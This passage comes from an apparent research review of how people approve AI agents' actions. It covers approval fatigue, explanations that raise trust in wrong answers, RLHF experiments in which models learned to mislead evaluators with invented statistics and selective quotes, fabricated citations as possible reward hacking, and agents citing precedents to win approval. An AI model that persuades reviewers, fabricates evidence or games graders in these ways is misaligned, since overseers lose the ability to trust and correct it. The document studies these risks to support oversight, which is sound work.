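Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as more of them arrive, would produce that decline. But the decline might partly reflect who the testers were. Hasty testers get through more prompts, so unless the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random, they would make up a larger share of the group that had already seen 50 prompts.

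If the testers approved safe commands at a rate of 97%, the approval rate among real Claude Code users, their discrimination (d') would be about 0.8. It was 1.26 for the people who saw a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

Approvals like these make very poor precedents. Each one multiplies the odds that an action is safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. If the reviewer has already seen 50 prompts, the multiplier is about 1.02. Even if an agent could cite forty independent approvals from reviewers at that stage, they would only slightly more than double the odds.

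Many actions never reach a reviewer. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow any program in Python or another general-purpose language, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. The pre-screening for a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), suggests that people do this to avoid interruptions. Thirteen of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

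In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of people said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. The 47.7% is far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, though the testers were different people doing different work. Some of those who say they read carefully may be mistaken, and others may read every word and still not see the danger.

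Reading an approval prompt carefully isn't always enough to catch a harmful command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. One prompt was for running a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but the harmful code was inside the file, so a user could have read the prompt closely and still approved it. Because these are all reports of harm, they can't show how often either problem occurs.

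### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users also see plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. They reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. The rejection rate for plans does at least show that users don't approve everything they are shown.

The contrast can't show how much of the difference comes from attention. Users often first see how the agent has understood the task when they read its plan, and they may reject the plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they have changed their mind. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, and little is lost if work hasn't begun. By the time the agent asks to run a command, the user has often already accepted the approach. An attentive user could therefore reject many plans and very few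 commands. Plans also give users more to judge than the single-line commands that Wang and colleagues found in most everyday prompts.

Rejecting a plan for being too long doesn't show that the user would notice a dangerous step in it, such as a deletion. A better comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, then count how many in each group caught it.

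### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose. A developer whose company depends on the database might have read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and still approved most of the dangerous commands, and real users may have even less reason to expect a trap. The figure could therefore be higher or lower outside the laboratory.

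Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It published the result when it announced that automated checks would replace most permission prompts by default, starting a week later, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without interruption. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but Anthropic chose to compare its automated check with an ordinary prompt rather than with a screen designed to help people notice danger.

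If it is even roughly right that 86% of reviewers already approve a dangerous command, adding a precedent could raise that rate by at most about 14 percentage points, and by at most about five among people who have seen more than 50 prompts. Researchers who tested precedents on tired reviewers could therefore find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that precedents are harmless. An effect would be easier to detect when people read requests and often refuse them, as they do with plans.

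### Habit as an unspoken precedent

Reviewers' behaviour also changes over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

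One innocent explanation for the rise in approvals is that the agents improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce both trends, since reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. Their other argument is more persuasive. If the agents' improvement were the cause, approvals should have risen with the date, but they rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date.

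A reviewer who has approved many similar requests without trouble may reason from precedent even if the agent never mentions it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about permissions at first, but after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones, "I stopped caring". A third of their survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a permission system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

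Inattention and persuasion partly overlap as explanations for approval. A skimming reviewer won't compare twelve table names with a list of dependencies, but may well notice "you approved this in March", which is short, familiar and gives a reason to stop reading. The appeal to precedent would then work by discouraging a check the reviewer might otherwise have made. Nobody appears to have tested this.

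### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people approve agents' actions without much attention because of how companies design and deploy the agents. Users have to get a job done and also judge each of the agent's steps, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users also gradually lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, so "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

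Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility, without documenting a case, that tired reviewers could make rationales more misleading. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, whether or not their actions are good. An agent could learn this way that mentioning an earlier approval gets requests through.

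Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise actions along the way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary. They reply that current safety rules still depend on human review, and that training on human preferences passes on the weaknesses of the people who give them.

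Their case is stronger for fatigue than for lost skill. Much of their evidence for lasting decline comes from self-reports or from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within a single session, too quickly for anyone to have lost their expertise, and a break might reverse it. We don't yet know whether months of approving requests leave a rested reviewer less able to spot a bad one.

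Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree that a stream of routine prompts wears people out. Anthropic hands most of the decisions to an automated check. Mitchell and colleagues would keep people involved but save their attention for decisions that need judgement, with enforced breaks and occasional planted errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. Either approach would send people fewer requests, and probably harder ones. A reviewer who gets five requests a day has time to read the rationale for each, so a bad rationale is more likely to mislead them than someone who never reads it.

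## How explanations raise trust in wrong recommendations

Even a reviewer who reads the rationale can approve a bad action, because a good explanation can make it look acceptable. In the 1970s, psychologists asked whether a reason needs any content to make people agree to a request.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

The best-known experiment on this question took place beside a copying machine at the City University of New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to pay for copies and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

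| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing when a request includes a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

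Popular accounts often leave out the second row of the table and report that any reason will do. Even the first row is weak evidence, because the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of only five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, puts the standard error of that 33-point rise at 14 points. The theory also depends on the empty reason working better for small favours than for large ones, but the standard error of that difference is 19 points, so it could easily be luck. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one, so on those figures the content of the reason mattered too.

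In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported evidence against the script theory. People at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", although both requests fit the script equally well. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. Folkes used different wording, so this was not an exact replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people "are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one the experiment is famous for.

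It isn't clear which row of the table an approval request belongs in. Clicking "approve" takes even less effort than letting a stranger make five copies, but the result may be a lost database. Langer and colleagues varied how much trouble the favour caused the person who granted it, and the favour inconvenienced no one else. A reviewer can approve a dangerous request without any trouble at the time. If people think about a reason because the request takes effort to grant, reviewers may treat a deletion like a small favour. If people do so because the stakes are high, reviewers may examine the reason for a deletion more closely, as the wariness about deletions in Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests.

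### Weighing a reason, or taking it as a sign

Langer and Folkes disagreed about how reasons persuade people. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo later developed, people weigh a message's content when they are motivated and able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as how confident or expert the speaker sounds.

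Suppose the database agent writes that nobody has queried the twelve tables for ninety days. A reviewer on the first route asks whether that is true and whether ninety days is long enough, since some reports run once a year. A reviewer on the second route sees a specific number, calmly stated, and infers that the agent has checked carefully.

It is often sensible to treat specific detail from a person as evidence of care. A colleague who can quote the date of the last query has probably looked it up, because inventing one would be risky and embarrassing. A language model can write a specific date as easily as a vague phrase, so specific detail from a model is much weaker evidence of care.

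The two routes should affect approval rates differently. If reviewers weigh content, rationales should raise approvals of good actions more than approvals of bad ones, making reviewers better at telling the two apart. If reviewers respond to form, both rates should rise together because reviewers have only become more lenient. This test can mislead, however, because a reviewer who reasons carefully from a false statement will also approve a bad action. Accepting bad advice therefore does not prove that the reviewer was careless.

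### Right and wrong advice alike

Researchers who build explainable AI originally hoped that a person who could see the AI's reasons would catch its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

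Later results are more mixed. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations increased overreliance and others in which they helped people use AI advice more efficiently. Statements of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced overreliance in one earlier study, and contrasts that exposed an inconsistency in the AI's output helped people reason more critically about it. A plausible reading is that an explanation helps when it gives people something to check the answer against, and does harm when it only gives reasons to accept the answer.

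Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight factual claims each, with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation in plain language. Everyone could click to open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. People had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which resembles an approval decision. Most named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. But people who also had an explanation used the documents less, and turned to them mainly when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

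So even an explanation that persuades nobody by itself can affect a decision, if people read it instead of checking the evidence. People given a wrong explanation that looked fine most needed to read the documents, but they had the least reason to open them.

The wording of the question also mattered. In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, but people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore asked whether to use the AI's prediction instead, and added a five-minute limit. An approval prompt likewise directs attention to the agent's proposal. A reviewer who had to answer "does anything still use these tables?" might check the database before reading the agent's rationale.

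### Good explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested which features of an explanation keep people's trust when the answer is wrong. They varied the style of the explanations but not the answers. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform, and gave each of them 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

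A language model wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it an answer to defend and instructed it to assume that the answer was correct, which puts it in much the same position as an agent that has made an honest mistake. They also specified a style on four dimensions:

- the kind of reasoning, such as a step-by-step argument, an analogy or example, or a bare statement
- the evidence, which was citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or nothing from outside the model
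- the tone, which was neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- the presentation, either plain text or text with visual emphasis such as bullet points and tables

Other models checked that each explanation followed its assigned style and rated how trustworthy it seemed. The researchers discarded the worst, so the experiment tests good explanations of wrong answers, which may be more convincing than average ones.

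The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

T is the trust rating that a user u gives, and E_u is the average over users. e_A is an explanation of a wrong answer in style s, and e_B is an ordinary explanation of the right answer. If users can tell the two apart, the gap will be large and negative. A gap of zero means users trust the wrong answer as much as the right one, and a positive gap means they trust it more.

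| Average trust (1 to 7) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 4.81 | 4.43 |
| Main reason: the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Main reason: own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

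Fan and colleagues emphasise the result in the second row. When people based their trust on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. The difference of 0.06 points could be chance. Across all ratings, though, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones, largely because those who relied on their own knowledge trusted them 1.3 points more. People chose their reasons after seeing the answer, so each row covers different people and questions. The rows don't show what would happen if a knowledgeable person had to rely on the explanation alone.

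Trust in wrong answers depended heavily on how easily people could catch the error. On easy questions, they marked wrong answers down by more than a point. On hard ones, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, and the same reversal appeared in medicine and business. An error in an approval request can likewise be easy for one reviewer to catch and hard for another. The engineer who built the billing report will know at once that one of the twelve tables feeds it, while a manager covering for that engineer can judge the request only by its rationale.

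People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers nearly 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.26 points less for those with only a high-school diploma. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. People who strongly trusted AI at the start lowered their ratings most when an answer was wrong, by 1.17 points, but their ratings started so high that they still trusted wrong answers more than other groups did.

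### Citations, statistics and a neutral tone

In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than explanations without outside evidence. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy, especially on technical questions. The two most effective combinations, with gaps of 0.91 and 0.86 points in favour of the wrong answer, both used citations and statistics in a neutral tone. Each of the 126 combinations had only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average, so luck probably helped decide which ranked highest. The evidence for the general advantage of citations is stronger because it comes from many more ratings.

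Analogies and examples, the style closest to an appeal to a similar case, had a less consistent effect. They raised trust in business, politics and history, social science and law, and mathematics and logic, where people may welcome something concrete. They made little difference in biology, medicine and the physical sciences. Three of the ten least effective combinations paired an analogy with an equation or proof. The analogies were mostly illustrations, such as comparing an investment to a diversified basket. None involved an earlier case in which someone had faced the same decision and it had turned out well.

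A rationale such as "Reviewers approved this clean-up in March and June, and forty runs produced no faults" has the features that did best in this experiment: references the reader could in principle look up, a statistic and a neutral tone. It would therefore probably raise trust too. The effect may be weaker, though, because an approval log may carry less authority than a medical textbook, and a reviewer may know from experience how little an approval means.

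Fan and colleagues measured reported trust, not whether people approved or rejected an action. The survey asked how much people trusted the AI's explanation, so someone could give a high rating and still want to check before deleting a table. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment compares explanation styles and cannot show how much an explanation adds to a bare recommendation. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than a reviewer would expect from a working agent, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 during the session.

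Dense factual detail persuades people in conversation too. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to use more factual claims, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. The experiments measured changes of opinion, and opinions are easier to shift than decisions with consequences, but the trade-off matters here because developers can make a model more persuasive and less accurate without meaning to.

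### How training can reward a convincing rationale

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The training therefore rewards answers for predicted human approval, although the developers want to reward correctness.

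Raters can accept more of a model's answers even when the model has not become more accurate. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 65% of its answers overall. If the model learns to argue so persuasively that raters accept 65% of its wrong answers, overall acceptance rises to 77.5%, with no change in accuracy. Without more persuasive arguments, the model would have to be right 75% of the time to reach the same acceptance rate. Training pushes towards whichever improvement is easier to find, and on difficult tasks it may be easier to argue better than to be right more often.

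The same logic underlies Mitchell and colleagues' warning about agents trained on approvals from tired reviewers. Attentive reviewers can cause the problem too if they can't tell relevant precedents from irrelevant or invented ones, because training will then reward all three kinds alike.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes per question, and ten programming students did the same for the programs, with ten minutes each. Training barely improved correctness, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers after it.

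| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are the same kind of measure as an unsafe approval rate, and they rose by 18 to 24 points. Inattention doesn't explain the rise, since people spent at least as long on the answers given after training. Training made the models' invented evidence more plausible, whereas before it had sometimes been nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct. The model also selectively cited real fragments of the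 passage that favoured its answer, which evaluators found hard to catch even when they checked the text.

### The dispute over that experiment

The numbers in the table are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut each passage to 482 tokens (short pieces of text), about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers. The model being trained usually couldn't find them either, so almost the only way it could improve its reward was to sound convincing.

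Chandna and colleagues fixed the reading-task set-up that used general chatbot ratings, switching to a newer model that could take in whole passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two set-ups. Training for the programming task had also cut short about a third of the problems. They thought this might have inflated the result, but would have been somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of it.

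The original team defended the design in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They wrote that cutting long texts is common and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long document either.

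The critics have the stronger argument about standard training. A developer who wants correct answers will normally give the model the material it needs, and 72% against 50% is a large difference. But the original team's second point fits the reviewer of an approval request fairly well. Someone who sees a command and a rationale, but neither the approval log nor the list of dependencies, is like a reward model that never saw the passage. Training on that person's approvals will reward rationales that sound good. Unlike the model in the experiment, the agent can usually look things up, so it can also improve honestly. How much training on approvals leads to persuasion probably depends on how much of the record reviewers can see.

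Chandna and colleagues also don't reject the general argument. They write that training on human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A reviewer who approves an agent's action is giving this kind of user feedback.

### Asking for sources and getting invented ones

More recent work has looked at citations, one kind of convincing detail. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of openly available models 900 questions on case law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. The further training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

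Naboulsi also changed only the prompt, and found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the assistants but not in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers might explain part of that difference, so Naboulsi tested another prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. Asking for citations still had a separate effect of 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered one.

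One further test suggests that training may have rewarded fake citations. Naboulsi built a simple evaluator that looked only at surface features of the citations and never checked whether they existed. It preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But if models fabricate because fabrication is rewarded, they should do so most on the questions where it is most tempting, and they didn't. Assistants may also invent sources because they have learned to do what a prompt asks, and the prompt asked for sources. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", since only an experiment that changed the reward during training could settle it.

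For approval requests, the cause of the inventions matters less than the effect of the prompt. A company worried about unsupported requests might require its agent to cite a precedent every time, but that kind of demand produced the inventions in Naboulsi's experiment. An agent that can search a real approval log has less need to invent, and the largest models may do better than the small to medium-sized ones Naboulsi tested. Still, if a precedent field is required, "none" needs to be an acceptable answer.

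Naboulsi also describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a larger model on 80 tasks whose scoring it could exploit. In 27% of episodes, they found signs that the model's reasoning was aimed at pleasing whoever graded it. Standard audits still rated the model as well behaved as before the training. The researchers chose the tasks because they were exploitable, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

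### Rewarding correct decisions instead

If training on approval is the problem, a developer could reward explanations based on the decisions they lead to. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using the task of telling human writing from AI writing. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read a short text with hints from a leading language model about what to look for. The hints included no recommendation.

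With those hints, people were right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI ones, so they called roughly 60% of both kinds human. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.06, meaning they could barely tell the two apart. The models were good at the task themselves, but their explanations tended to list signs of human authorship whatever the text was, even though nobody had asked for one-sided evidence.

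Shu and colleagues then trained a small predictor on the volunteers' decisions. Given a text x and an explanation e, it estimates the probability S that a person will make a particular decision a. They used it to reward another model's explanations by the formula

r = log S(a = y | x, e)

where y is the correct answer. An explanation scores well if people who read it are likely to decide correctly, however much or little they would like it. In a new experiment, people with these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, at least eight percentage points more than people with explanations trained on human preferences or on the model's own accuracy. On a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech, they reached 61.7%, which was over ten points better than with explanations from an ordinary prompt.

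These accuracy levels are modest, and the method depends on knowing the right answer for every training example. The researchers had those answers because they already knew the origin of each text. When an agent acts, a company learns at once whether a reviewer clicked "approve", but may not learn for months, if ever, whether the deletion was a mistake. Approvals are therefore much easier to collect as training data than correct decisions. The same predictor would also work with approval as its target, but replacing y with "approve" in the formula would reward whatever rationale is most likely to get the action approved, whether or not the action is right.

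## How past cases and outcomes sway decisions

Training on approvals will teach an agent to cite precedents only if precedents win approvals. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether they do with human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues came fairly close when they tested four approval screens on 80 people. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one presented them as a log of earlier events and the other arranged them around the action's consequences. People approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the log and 24.2% with the consequences screen, a gap that could easily be chance. But the experiment did not vary whether the agent cited a precedent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* varied whether the user, a model or the user's standing rules made the decision, but not the reasons the agent gave.

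The closest evidence comes from studies of people who learned how earlier decisions had turned out, judges who were randomly assigned precedents, people who saw similar past cases alongside an AI's advice, and language models that approve or deny requests.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. For example, a reviewer who hears that the March clean-up caused no faults may conclude that approving it was a good decision, when it may have been a bad decision that turned out well.

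In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 has chest pain, and a bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation kills 8% of patients, and his physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to +3 (clearly right). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the last eight students said, when asked, that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias.

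The result came from only twenty students, but it held up in a larger study. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass scenario with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people thought that outcomes should not count, and even they rated it higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). People who read about a success were also somewhat more likely to think that most others would have made the same choice, so a good result may make an earlier approval seem normal as well as wise.

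Both versions of the bypass scenario stated the outcome, so nobody can tell how much success raises the rating and how much failure lowers it. This matters for approval requests because an agent with a favourable record chooses between reporting a success and saying nothing, and the scenario didn't test that comparison.

In their last experiment, which comes closer to an approval, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for them both, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red and half black, and nobody knew the mix in the other. Students first said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let the classmate make two further choices for them. Then they learned that the classmate had drawn once from each deck and had either won both times or lost both times, and they answered again.

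After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 less. More than half of the students didn't change their answers, but most of those who did became more willing after wins and less willing after losses. This happened even when the winner had chosen badly. In some versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first. The winner's red card suggested that this deck held more red cards than black, so it made sense to stay with it, but the winner switched to the ordinary deck. The loser also switched, which was the right choice after a loss. Even so, 13 of 29 students became more willing to trust the winner, compared with 3 of 29 for the loser.

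The money was imaginary and the students were taking a course on decision-making, so the size of the effect may not carry over to decisions about a company's database. But the students' task resembled that of a reviewer, who must decide whether to let someone else's choice go ahead after hearing how their earlier choices went.

Baron and Hershey also explain that a good outcome is a fair reason to think better of a decision when the person judging it doesn't know the odds or what the decision-maker knew. Reviewers are often in that position. Outcome bias is giving results more weight than they deserve as evidence. The bypass scenario stated the odds, so one patient's survival should not have affected how people judged the decision. Likewise, forty more successes should hardly affect a reviewer who already knows that one deletion in a thousand goes wrong, but these experiments suggest that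 they will sway some reviewers.

### Near misses that look like successes

Some successes an agent cites may have nearly been failures. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. They also distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Two engineers could agree on a failure rate, yet the one who had experienced several near misses might be more comfortable with it.

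One of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments has nearly the design needed to study precedent. They showed two groups the same failure data, but only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. In a later paper, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. NASA's managers treated the eroded O-rings in much the same way.

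Near misses can also make people more careful if they see them as disasters that almost happened. In an approval request, the agent describes the past case. "The June clean-up completed and service continued" and "an engineer restored a deleted table eleven minutes before the billing run" could both accurately describe the same afternoon. A reviewer who reads only the first description wouldn't know there had been a near miss.

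### Judges who cite a precedent and decide on other grounds

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested the effect of precedent on judges, the people who should be most likely to follow it. They gave the judges a real appeal from an international tribunal and randomly varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the earlier ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's personal details.

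Only 32 judges took part, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Spamann and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a similar experiment in *Judges in the Lab*, with 299 judges from seven countries. Each judge was given a precedent that went against the defendant, for the defendant or strongly for the defendant. The precedent again had a barely detectable effect.

These are the only experiments here that randomly assigned precedents and recorded real professional judgments, and they are evidence against the idea that precedents sway people automatically. But a precedent could have more influence on someone reviewing an agent's action, who may have less time and information than the judges did. The judges had up to 55 minutes, a statement of facts, the trial judgment, the statute and legal briefs. The database agent's reviewer has a command, twelve table names and perhaps a few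 seconds, so "you approved this in March" may be the most informative thing on the screen.

The mismatch between the judges' reasons and their decisions suggests that companies could also misread their own approval logs. If a reviewer writes "same as March" beside an approval, the March case may have led to the decision, or the reviewer may have cited it only to justify the decision. What people cite also depends partly on what they happen to find. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) reports that Wikipedia articles on decided cases, written by law students, influenced which decisions judges cited.

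### Similar cases beside an AI's advice

Some AI systems explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases. Researchers call this an example-based explanation, and it is the closest thing in their experiments to an appeal to a similar case. Its effects have varied widely.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) summarise two experiments in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In one, by van der Waa and colleagues, examples made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong. In the other, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people followed the AI more often when shown examples, even random ones.

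Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the experiment had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. In the version with ordinary examples, people saw the genuine review and the fake review most similar to the one they were judging. Following the AI more often was sensible, because it was right 87% of the time and unaided people do little better than chance at this task. But random examples gave people no reason to follow it more often, and would presumably have lent the same support to a much worse AI.

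Lai and Tan also found that people trusted the AI's predictions more when the screen stated its accuracy, even if the stated figure was poor. People interpreted the figure better when it was given as a count, such as "5 out of 10", than as a percentage. An agent that says "this worked the last forty times" is using the clearer form, but some reviewers may find any number reassuring.

In a pilot study, Jakubik and colleagues showed 121 people loan applications with an AI's advice on whether to lend. Some of them also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice. People who saw these forecasts followed wrong advice 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the advice. This is only weak evidence about the effect of past outcomes, because the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.14) and participants saw forecasts rather than actual results.

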